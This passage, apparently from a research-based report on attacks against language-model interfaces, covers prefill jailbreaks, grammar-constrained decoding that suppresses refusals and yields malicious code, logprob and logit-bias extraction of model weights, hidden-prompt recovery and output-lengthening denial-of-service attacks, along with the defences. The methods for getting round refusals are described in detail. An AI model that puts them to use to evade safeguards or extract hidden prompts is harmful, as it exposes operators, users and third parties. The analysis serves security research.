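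Prefill worked on all 50 models, often on more than 95 percent of requests. On five of the six large, recent models that the researchers studied most closely, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on between 74 and more than 90 percent of requests, and all the kinds together succeeded on nearly 100 percent. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable, at about 32 percent for the best single kind and 75 percent for all of them together. Repeated attempts alone accounted for much of the result on DeepSeek-R1, which gave a harmful answer to 83 percent of requests without any prefill. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more reliably without prefill, but the best single kind succeeded on over 90 percent of requests.

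The most effective of the 23 kinds of prefill had an average success rate of 73.7 percent across the six models, while others stayed below 20 percent. A developer who tests a single prefill may therefore conclude that a vulnerable model is safe. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they were more vulnerable.

People can also remove refusals from an open-weight model by editing its weights. Struppek and colleagues tested three models that others had edited this way, and they gave harmful answers to 78 to 98 percent of requests, about as many as with prefill. Training a model to resist prefill therefore removes an easy method but leaves weight editing available. For gpt-oss-120b, another model rated the answers obtained by prefill better than those from the edited weights in 86.9 percent of comparisons. For both versions of Qwen3-Next,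 the edited weights gave better answers than prefill.

The requests mostly asked for general information, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The figures measure how often the models stopped refusing, and the models may have given real help with a weapon less often than that.

### When the model reasons first

A caller can prefill the start of a reasoning model's reasoning or of its final answer. Struppek and colleagues mostly prefilled the reasoning. On most models, the harmful content then appeared there, and the final answer was often a refusal. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning typically contained well-organised instructions or working code. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that prefill made the reasoning less safe to a greater degree than the final answer. A developer who grades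 only final answers would miss this harmful content. An operator can withhold most of it from callers by hiding the reasoning, but someone who runs the weights can read all of it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more resistant. When the researchers put the prefill in its reasoning, it gave harmful help on only 25 percent of requests, even when they tried every kind of prefill. It usually noted briefly that the request was not allowed and then refused. When they put the prefill in the final answer and the model did no reasoning, it gave harmful help on at least 99 percent of requests. Skipping the reasoning also lowered its score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2 percent. But a prefill adapted to this model succeeded on 92.2 percent of requests and lowered the test score by only 4.8 points. On Qwen3-Next, an adapted prefill raised success from about 32 to 55 percent.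 A model that resists general-purpose prefills may therefore still be vulnerable to one written for it.

### The same words in the user's turn

The position of the text matters more than its wording. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (January 2026) put the same encouraging text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the answer, on 32 open-weight models. In the user's message, it raised attack success by an average of 2.8 points when the models reasoned first and 5.0 points when they did not. At the start of the answer, it raised success by 34.6 and 41.4 points, respectively. Only a few control tokens, which close one turn and open the next, separate the two positions.

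Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what training rewards. Developers score only the assistant's tokens, so a model learns to evaluate what the user writes and to continue what the assistant has written. It gets almost no practice at finding fault with the start of its own answer, a gap that recovery examples fill.

The team also tried hosted models. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got an unsafe response.

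| Model | Without the added text | With the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Some of the low figures may not reflect the models' weights. DeepSeek and Anthropic documented a way to supply the start of an answer, called prefill, and Li and colleagues used the same arrangement of messages for the other companies' models. A server that does not support prefill may treat the text as an earlier, finished turn, which would explain why GPT-5.2's result did not change at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did accept prefill, so its result does show that a hosted system can continue a caller's text and still refuse nearly every harmful request. The experiment cannot show whether the model or a separate filter refused those requests,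 and it used prefills that were not written for any particular model.

### How a fixed format removes a refusal

In constrained decoding, the caller limits which tokens may appear in the answer without writing any of it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the server turns the caller's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for valid output. After every token, the server works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, if a field must contain a number, the model cannot start a sentence there.

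The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token v in A is

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u ∈ A} p(u)

Suppose a model given a dangerous programming request refuses with probability 0.95, writes harmful code with probability 0.03, and writes harmless code with probability 0.02. If the required format rules out the refusal, the other two probabilities are divided by their sum, 0.05, and become 0.6 and 0.4. Harmful code is now twenty times as likely, although the weights and the prompt have not changed.

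A required format prevents the model from refusing only if it leaves no place to write a refusal. A schema with a free-text field still lets the model decline there, whereas one that allows only numbers or a short list of labels does not. Such narrow formats also can't hold much harmful content. A format that allows only program code is more serious, because it excludes ordinary sentences but can express almost any harmful program.

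### Ordinary programming languages as the format

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (June 2026), Zhang, Lu and Li asked ten models for malicious programs and required the output to follow Python's normal grammar. Five models ran on the researchers' own machines and five on hosted services. The requests came from two published collections, with 182 and 320 items.

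The average attack success rate, the share of requests that got harmful output, rose from 54.9 to 81.8 percent on the local models and from 22.0 to 67.4 percent on the hosted ones. A stricter measure, the share of requests for which the code did what was requested, rose from 36.6 to 54.6 percent on the local models and from 11.0 to 36.6 percent on the hosted ones. The table shows results for five of the models on the smaller collection.

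| Model | Harmful output, free format | Harmful output, Python only | Code fits request, free format | Code fits request, Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26.9% | 82.8% | 23.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3% | 63.4% | 36.5% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 (hosted) | 32.1% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 44.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (hosted) | 14.8% | 66.3% | 13.7% | 31.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (hosted) | 20.3% | 85.5% | 17.4% | 64.3% |

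The format mattered most for models that usually refused. Llama-3-8B already complied with most requests, so there were few refusals to remove. On the larger collection, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful output rose from 48.7 to 70.1 percent, but the share of code that did what the request asked fell from 34.0 to 27.0 percent. Some of the additional harmful outputs were therefore programs that would not have worked as intended. All these figures come from an automated judge. In a manual check of 100 answers, people agreed with its ratings 87 percent of the time on harmfulness and 85 percent on whether the code fitted the request.

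GPT-5 often responded to the format by writing a program that did nothing. Such a program is a sensible substitute for a refusal, but it always took the same form. When Zhang and colleagues used slightly stricter rules that excluded that form, the attack's success rate on GPT-5 rose from 55.5 to 70.3 percent.

### Teaching a model to write harmless code instead

The same study proposes a defence that works when a refusal is impossible. The researchers used pairs of answers to malicious requests to train models to prefer a plain-language refusal to harmless code, and harmless code to harmful code. The harmless code consists of varied, unrelated programs from a public collection, so no single rule can exclude all of it.

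The ranking fits the way masking works. If training left the probability of refusal in the example above at 0.95 but changed harmless code to 0.049 and harmful code to 0.001, the model would produce harmful code only 2 percent of the time under a format that forbids refusals. This change would be hard to notice in a test without the format, because the model refuses 95 percent of the time both before and after training.

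The next table shows average attack success across both collections under the Python-only format. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to prefer only plain-language refusals over harmful code.

| Model | No added training | Refusals only | Refusals and harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

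Training on refusals alone made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B look safe in a free format, where the attack success rate fell from 28.4 to 5.4 percent, but it barely helped when the format was restricted. The combined training also held up fairly well against an attacker who revised the rules up to ten times after seeing the model's output, with a highest success rate of 12.6 percent.

The training's effect on ordinary coding ability varied by model. The share of ordinary programming problems that Llama-3-8B solved on the first try fell from 53.7 to 46.9 percent. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost less than two points, and Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly, probably because the training also included 40,000 ordinary coding tasks. These scores do not measure another drawback. If the model mistakes an honest request for a malicious one, the developer receives an unrelated program with no explanation, and an automated system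 might run it.

### Why prefill is easier to withdraw

Most legitimate uses of prefill have a substitute. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide from when prefill was a recommended technique, lists skipping introductory remarks, enforcing a format such as JSON (a common text format for exchanging data between programs), and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Structured output, companies' name for constrained decoding with a schema, enforces JSON more reliably than prefill can. The Japanese company Classmethod had planned to include prefill in a comparison of ways to get structured answers from Claude, but its *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) tested only Anthropic's two forms of structured output. Clear instructions can handle many of the other uses, though probably with less control over style.

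Structured output has no equally good substitute. Programs need it to extract data from documents, fill in forms, build user interfaces and call tools, and a missing field or misplaced bracket can stop them. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI reported that a new GPT-4o model followed complicated schemas 93 percent of the time through training alone and 100 percent with constrained decoding. At 93 percent per step, a process with ten independent steps would succeed only 48 percent of the time (0.93¹⁰). Newer models may do better without constraints, but developers would still have to write code to handle every possible error.

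An operator could continue to accept schemas for data but not grammars for whole programming languages, which would rule out the case that Zhang and colleagues tested. Developers who use such grammars to get code without syntax errors would then have to check the code themselves and request it again if the check fails.

### A format that always leaves room for a refusal

The other option is to treat a refusal as valid output whatever the format. In the example with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the refusal would keep its 0.95. OpenAI and Anthropic both document something like this for schemas. OpenAI returns a refusal in a separate field, and its current guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists as a benefit that software can detect refusals automatically. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the response carries a label that identifies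 it. Anthropic also applies the grammar only to the model's direct output, so the model can still reason freely before it answers.

Honest users lose little from this. Their programs must already handle answers cut off at the length limit, and a labelled refusal is safer than invented data in the correct format.

The exception for refusals has to cover every kind of format an interface accepts. The two companies describe it for schemas, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 still gave more harmful answers under a programming-language grammar. Either the model had no way to refuse under that grammar or it rarely did so. The exception should also remain available throughout the answer, because a model may start to comply and detect the harm only later. The model needs training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed to refuse at that point.

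Even a perfect exception for refusals would only restore the refusals that the model gives in a free format. Without any format constraint, the hosted models in the programming study still produced harmful output for 22 percent of requests, and the exception would not change that. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that structured output can also weaken safeguards in other ways, on both open-weight and hosted models. Operators therefore need to include structured output in their safety tests.

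Someone who runs a model from downloaded weights decides whether the required format allows a refusal. The developer can only train the model to produce something harmless when it cannot refuse.

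## What do token probabilities reveal to a caller?

Token probabilities can reveal the size of a hosted model's internal vectors, the weights of its last layer, and parts of a prompt that the operator meant to hide. Researchers used them to measure the vector size of five OpenAI models and to copy the last layer of two. An operator can make this much harder by restricting access to logprobs and logit bias. The restrictions also hinder developers who use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence, and outsiders who could use them to check which model they are getting.

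### Why the scores depend on each other

A model doesn't compute its logits independently. It first condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The last layer then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix:

z = W h

Here h is the hidden vector, and its length d is the model's hidden size. W has one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary, and z contains the logits. W is the same for every prompt, while h and z change.

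The table shows a toy model with five tokens and a hidden size of two. Token 4, for example, has the weights 2 and −1, so its logit for prompt A is 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5.

| Token | Weights | Prompt A, h = (3, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 2) | Prompt C, h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −1 |

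The hidden vector for C is the sum of the hidden vectors for A and B, so each logit for C is the sum of the logits for A and B. Any other pair of numbers is also a weighted sum of (3, 1) and (1, 2), and its logits are the same weighted sum of columns A and B. So someone who knows these two columns and learns only the logits of tokens 1 and 2 for a new prompt can calculate the other three logits.

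Each of the toy model's outputs has five logits, but all the outputs lie in a two-dimensional plane because the hidden size is two. In the Llama model with seven billion weights, each output has 32,000 logits, but all the outputs lie in a subspace of 4,096 dimensions, which reveals that the hidden size is 4,096.

They also reveal much of W, though not its exact values. If someone doubled every weight in the toy matrix and halved every hidden vector, the logits would stay the same. More generally, for any invertible d × d matrix G,

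W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

so an observer can recover W only up to an unknown linear transformation.

Services return logprobs instead of logits, which also hides the logits' common level. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a caller can recover only the differences between logits. This hardly hinders an attacker, because the differences lie in a small subspace too.

### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

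In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested this reasoning on six open-weight models, whose hidden sizes they could check. Their estimates were within one of the true size for five of the models. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and the weights showed that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The researchers then attacked five of OpenAI's hosted models with the company's permission. These models returned logprobs for only a few tokens at a time, but callers could learn the rest by combining those logprobs with logit bias. OpenAI confirmed the hidden sizes they recovered for all five models.

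| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the whole last layer only from ada and babbage. After they aligned the extracted weights for ada with the real ones, the typical error was 0.0005. For the open-weight models, a random matrix would have been off by about 0.02. The researchers later deleted the data and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models.

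Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and published their estimate for a version of gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions but guessed that the true size was 4,096, since faulty outputs can only inflate the measurement and developers traditionally choose powers of two. From this they inferred that the model probably used about seven billion weights for each token.

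Both guesses are weak. The confirmed hidden size of babbage-002, 1,536, is not a power of two, nor are two of the four hidden sizes in the Llama family. The number of weights also depends on the number of layers, which the logits don't show.

### What the last layer is worth

An attacker who has only W is far from having a working copy of the model. In the Llama model above, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, roughly 2 percent of the model's weights. W turns hidden vectors into logits, but the attacker would still need all the other layers to compute those vectors.

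In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and his co-authors write that the attack probably can't be extended to the rest of the model. The attack relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and the operations before that step are not linear.

The theft also leaves the model's refusals intact, because the attacker still has to send every request to the operator's server. The researchers see no immediate practical consequences, although they suggest that the stolen layer might improve other attacks. They leave open whether this kind of theft is a greater threat than distillation, which produces only an approximation of the model, but one that the attacker can use.

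The clearest loss is commercial secrecy. The hidden size roughly indicates how large a model is, and OpenAI considered it sensitive enough to ask that two of the numbers stay private. The attack also disproved a common assumption, which the researchers say they had shared, that extracting exact weights from a large hosted model was impractical.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

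Since then, a logit bias on OpenAI's interface has still affected which token the model writes, but not the logprobs that the caller sees. Carlini and colleagues had found their attack about ten times cheaper when a caller could combine the two features. The attack remains possible with logit bias alone, because the caller can still see which token the model writes.

The higher price may offer less protection than it seems to. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find a model's subspace only once and can then publish it. Others can then reconstruct full outputs from a few thousand values instead of one for every token in the vocabulary.

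Removing logit bias would stop these attacks, and Anthropic was never exposed because it did not offer the feature. But developers use logit bias to control a model's wording, and OpenAI still documents it in its help pages. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of tokens the model must not write, which would preserve some of these uses.

They also describe ways to change the model or its outputs. A developer could add random noise to the logits, which would lower output quality somewhat, or add extra dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is. Limiting the number of biased requests for each prompt is harder, because an attacker can spread them over many accounts and the operator would have to keep records of everyone's prompts.

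In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues determined the number format of a model's logits from the logprobs in a single response. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32 bits per number, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The format reveals much less about a model than a layer of weights would, but finding it doesn't require logit bias.

### A leak through rounding

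Logit bias can reveal the common level of the logits even when the server returns only the chosen token. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that rounding causes this leak. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the numbers they can represent are farther apart at large values than at small ones.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It stores 9.94 and 9.91 as different numbers, but it rounds both 10.04 and 10.01 to 10.0. Two logits that differ by the same amount can therefore stay distinct or become tied, depending on how large they are after the server adds the bias. In exact arithmetic, the same token would have the higher logit in both cases.

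The method works under several conditions:

- The server accepts a separate bias for each token and adds it to the original logits in 32-bit arithmetic.
- It always picks the top-scoring token and breaks ties in a fixed order.
- The logits for a repeated prompt are identical down to the last bit.
- The logits lie in a range that the attacker knows or can search, and the permitted bias is large enough for that range.

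Chen and Gong tested 11 open-weight models with between 14 million and 4 billion weights, on 64 prompts each. Using one assumed range per model, they recovered two original logits exactly for 504 of the 704 prompts, which were all the cases where the logits lay within that range. For the rest, the method gave a wrong answer 103 times and no answer 97 times. A wider search on saved logits raised the exact results to 632 and gave no wrong ones.

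The researchers had chosen the assumed ranges by looking at the real logits for other prompts, which an outsider could not do. Searching all the ranges on one small model took about 2,400 calls per prompt. Searching only two promising ranges on Qwen3-0.6B took about 119 calls on average and succeeded on all 128 prompts with each of three common server programs: vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp.

These were all experimental servers, and nobody has measured how many commercial services meet the conditions. A busy service may not meet them. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size (the number of prompts processed together), the logits shifted slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs differed between two batch sizes.

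The practical gain for an attacker is also limited, because existing attacks already recover the differences between logits and rounding adds only their common level. With both, Chen and Gong reconstructed the complete last layer of a tiny model with a 512-token vocabulary and a hidden size of 64, again up to a linear transformation. This took about 14,300 token choices for each prompt, roughly 98 percent of them to recover the differences.

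The fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. The top logit is then always zero before the bias is added, and two sets of logits that differ only by a constant become identical. In 38,968 comparisons between such sets, the chosen tokens differed 2,578 times without the fix and never with it. Subtracting the maximum after adding the bias did not help, because the rounding had already happened.

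Ordinary users would hardly notice the fix. It altered no choices under 9,216 random biases, and 369 under 3,168 biases that the researchers had placed very close to a tie. The fix does not hide the differences between logits, so an operator who wants to protect the last layer still has to restrict logit bias.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

A model's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including any part that the caller can't see. The system prompt may contain private information, and the application's maker may regard it as a trade secret. The privacy of users' prompts can also be at risk. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a system in which several parties share the work of running a model, and the last party sees the answer but not the prompt.

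Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the target model's logprobs. They used logprobs from many tokens of the answer, rather than only the first token as in earlier work, because models tend to repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt as they answer.

The small subspace made this practical. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they calculate that about 4,600 logprobs per answer token would carry the same information as all 100,277. Their experiments used open-weight models, whose logprobs they could read directly. The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered word for word, with the new method reading 32 tokens of each answer.

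| Hidden prompts | Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat, new method | Llama 3 Instruct, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those used in training | 23.4% | 45.4% | 32.6% |
| Programming requests | 16.9% | 56.7% | 21.6% |
| Conversational requests | 6.6% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

A longer run on Llama 2 Chat recovered 60.5 percent of the programming requests. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough post-training made its prompts harder to recover.

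System prompts were much harder to recover than user prompts. The method scored 88.9 percent on ordinary instructions but only 38.3 and 34.1 percent on two collections of system prompts. The score combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of true tokens that the method finds. Fine-tuning on 50 examples from each collection raised the system prompt scores to 50.7 and 43.7 percent. An attacker would get fragments of a system prompt, which might still be enough to reveal its purpose.

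Nazir and colleagues note that an operator could easily block their attack by removing logit bias, which callers need to get logprobs for arbitrary tokens, but that this would make the interface less useful. Removing it also wouldn't end prompt recovery, because the text of an answer contains clues to the prompt too. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict text backwards, from the answer to the prompt. The model needs only one answer and no probabilities.

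On 100 test prompts, they report an exact-match score of 64.8 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and 17 percent for Llama 2 Chat. They define an exact match as an identical prompt, but they report a lower average token overlap for Qwen3, 63.6 percent. That would be impossible under the usual definitions, because each identical prompt has an overlap of 100 percent, so the average overlap must be at least as high as the exact-match score. The exact-match scores may therefore show the share of matching tokens instead of the share of prompts recovered in full.

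The setting also favoured the attacker. The prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, and the researchers had fine-tuned their model on 400 others from the same collection. Given answers from GPT-4o, the model often recovered the prompts' general meaning but far less of their wording. An operator should still assume that a determined user can learn roughly what a system prompt contains, and keep passwords and personal data out of it.

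### Details that nobody asked about

Probabilities can also contain information missing from the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three open-weight models a picture and asked whether it contained a certain object. The models answered with one word, and the researchers trained probes to read other facts about the picture from the logits that produced that word.

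One probe used a model's logits to predict whether a photograph contained a person when the question put to the model was about something else. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the logits for "yes" and "no" alone gave 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. Accuracy was 58 percent with the top 20 logits, which Fedzechkina and colleagues say many commercial interfaces provide, and 92 percent with the top several hundred.

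A short list therefore leaks far less than a long one, but it still leaks something. The leak matters only when someone other than the uploader sees the probabilities, since the uploader already knows what is in the picture. For example, a company that checks customers' photographs and passes the logprobs to a business partner could disclose more than the yes-or-no answer it meant to share.

### Probabilities as a guide to jailbreaks

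An attacker who sees only text learns little from a refusal. If one wording gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and another once in 500, both seem to fail, and the attacker needs thousands of answers to tell which works better. Token probabilities can show the difference after a single call. Geh and colleagues used a model's scores this way in the search behind their tokenization attack.

Token probabilities help guide an attack, but attackers can do without them. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, random tokenizations worked, though less often than a guided search, and Feng and colleagues' random letter changes needed no probabilities. Withholding logprobs mainly increases the number of tries an attacker needs, so it works best with a limit on tries.

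### What users and auditors lose

Developers use logprobs to find out how confident a model is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers it assigns a probability of 80 percent are correct. Without logprobs, a developer has to estimate each probability by asking the same question repeatedly. If the true probability is 80 percent, an estimate from 100 answers still has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

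Limits on which logprobs a caller can request also affect ordinary applications. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer sorting headlines into categories wanted the probability of every category, even those outside the top tokens. Another user replied that OpenAI was probably preventing this to protect its models from theft. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, the March 2024 change similarly affected a developer whose program relied on a bias to change the returned logprobs.

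Withholding token probabilities also makes safety research less precise. For example, Qi and colleagues needed full probability distributions to measure how far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches, so nobody could repeat their measurement on a hosted model that returns only text. Outside researchers would also need to sample about 10,000 answers to have a good chance of seeing an opening that occurs once in 10,000 answers, whereas a logprob shows this risk directly if the token is on the returned list.

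Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak is useful for audits because a model's subspace identifies it, like a signature. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the operator has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes, the last layer is different. In tests on open-weight models, they could distinguish even successive versions from the same training run.

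Customers could use this to notice an unannounced update, and the developer of an open-weight model could catch a company selling access to it in breach of its licence. The test can't prove a company is innocent, since slight fine-tuning changes the signature. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm to operators and would prefer companies to keep the access open.

Their argument is strong for the last layer, because stealing it has had no known practical consequences. It is weaker for hidden prompts and jailbreak searches, where the victims may be users or third parties who have no say in what the interface reveals.

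However, auditors and the public don't need the same access. An operator can give ordinary callers logprobs for a few top tokens, unaffected by any logit bias, which is enough for many confidence estimates. It can give full distributions to auditors who agree to keep certain results private, just as Carlini and colleagues withheld the hidden sizes of the GPT-3.5 models.

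## What happens when a model is kept from stopping?

A model that does not end its answer keeps writing until the server cuts it off. The operator has to compute every token, and on a busy server other users may wait longer. Researchers have used specially chosen inputs to make models write answers many times longer than usual, and have trained models to use about twice as many tokens for ordinary-looking text. Token limits contain both attacks, but tight limits also cut off honest users who need long answers.

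### What ends an answer

An answer ends when the model writes the end token, or when the server cuts it off at a stop sequence or the length cap. According to *Non-Halting Queries* (2024), models learn to end their turn in the later training that teaches them to follow instructions and hold conversations.

A stop sequence ends the output only if the model writes that string, so the cap is the only one of the three that guarantees an end.

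A simple model shows how much depends on the end token. Suppose it has the same probability q at every step and the cap is B tokens. The average length is then

E[N] = (1 − (1 − q)ᴮ) / q

With q at 0.2 percent and a high cap, answers average 500 tokens. If an attack lowers q to 0.01 percent and the cap is 32,000, they average about 9,600. (In real answers, q is tiny in the middle of a sentence and high at a natural ending.)

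At temperature 0, a model can repeat itself forever. *Non-Halting Queries* proves that the output never ends once a repeating sequence grows longer than the context window, the stretch of text the model can take into account. The model then receives the same input as one cycle earlier, so the same token scores highest again.

### What a long answer costs

The server runs the model once for every token it generates, so the computation grows at least in proportion to the answer's length. If an answer usually takes 500 tokens and the cap is 32,000, an answer that reaches the cap is 64 times the usual length. The server also stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens and reads them again for each new one. Ignoring the prompt, the longer answer needs about 64², or 4,096, times as many of these reads, though they are only part of the work.

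A few such requests can dominate a service. If a fraction f of requests is hostile and each produces A times the normal output, their share of all output is

f · A / (1 − f + f · A)

With A at 64, one hostile request in a hundred accounts for 39 percent of the output.

Attackers who pay by the token bear the cost of the extra output. When they pay a fixed fee, as many subscribers do, the operator bears it. The victim can also be another customer. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes hostile text in a document or code repository that makes an honest user's request expensive.

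### How long the answers get

In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (December 2025), Manu, Guo and colleagues measured how far short inputs could delay the end token. They trained a small model to write such inputs and ran 1,000 trials on each of four open-weight models, with a cap of 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Average tokens, no attack | Average tokens, attack | Attacked answers that hit the cap |
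|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 369 | 2,055 | 0.0% |

Average length rose by a factor of about two to six. These are small, old models, and the researchers had them continue plain text, which may make them less likely to stop than in a chat application. A second method, which searched for short strings of English words, did not always beat random words. On DeepSeek-Coder, random words made the answer outgrow the context window in 16.3 percent of trials, while the words found by the search did so in 13.3 percent.

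In the same month, *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that larger, hosted models were vulnerable. It attacked eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with an automated search that used only the length of each answer. The search found short inputs that drove answers to the study's cap of 4,096 tokens, so the results don't show how long the answers would have been without the cap. Inputs found for one DeepSeek model also worked on others fine-tuned on the same data, but much less well on models that shared only its architecture, so Li and colleagues infer that the weakness probably arises in fine-tuning.

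Reasoning models give an attacker more room to lengthen the output because they can write thousands of tokens before the answer. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short puzzles that make other models reason at great length, and tested the puzzles on ten models. The table shows average output in tokens.

| Model | Simple factual questions | Competition mathematics | Attack |
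|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

On average, the puzzles led to 16 times as much output as simple questions, but only 1.6 times as much as competition problems. Legitimate hard problems also need long reasoning, so an operator cannot treat length alone as evidence of an attack.

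In November 2026, Miao and colleagues reported an attack that produced longer answers than the earlier attacks they tested. It made a DeepSeek reasoning model with seven billion weights write an average of 13,346 tokens on school mathematics instead of 424, or 31.5 times as many. The attack requires access to the weights, and it multiplied output by only 3.3 on QwQ-32B and 7.8 on gpt-oss-20b.

### Do other users have to wait?

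Even a low rate of requests can fill a server. The average number of answers in progress equals the arrival rate times the duration, so ten requests a minute that take four minutes each keep 40 answers running. Li and colleagues sent hostile requests at this rate to their own server, which had four consumer graphics cards. The server ran out of memory after about 80 requests, and many later ones failed. They also report delays up to 100 times as long as normal and throughput as low as 1 percent of normal. In their paper's introduction, they attribute these figures to a server with 16 processors, which doesn't match the machines described in the evaluation.

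Better serving software can isolate users from each other. With continuous batching, the server works on many answers at once and admits a waiting request as soon as any answer finishes. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on vLLM with Qwen3-8B in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. When half to three quarters of the requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7 percent longer.

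This isolation lasts only while the server has free memory. In the same study's main comparison, one existing attack raised the average wait for a first token on a Gemma model from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds, because the server repeatedly interrupted answers to free memory. Another attack had no effect. Miao and colleagues, who also used vLLM, found that the wait roughly doubled or tripled when 10 percent of requests were hostile. The effect on other users therefore depends on both how full the server's memory is and how long the hostile answers are.

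### More tokens for the same text

A tampered model can raise costs without writing longer text. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor trains the model to write non-canonical tokens, which spell the same text in smaller pieces, and returns the model with its tokenizer unchanged. In the paper's example, "team" is normally split into "tea" and "m", but the model might write "t", "e", "a" and "m", which takes twice as many steps.

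The researchers divided the number of tokens in each answer by the number the tokenizer would use for the same text. An untampered model scores about 1. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

| Model | Tokens relative to normal | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.46 | 81.9% | 80.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.99 | 68.7% | 75.4% |
| Falcon3-7B | 2.09 | 83.6% | 82.1% |
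| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.23 | 82.3% | 81.6% |

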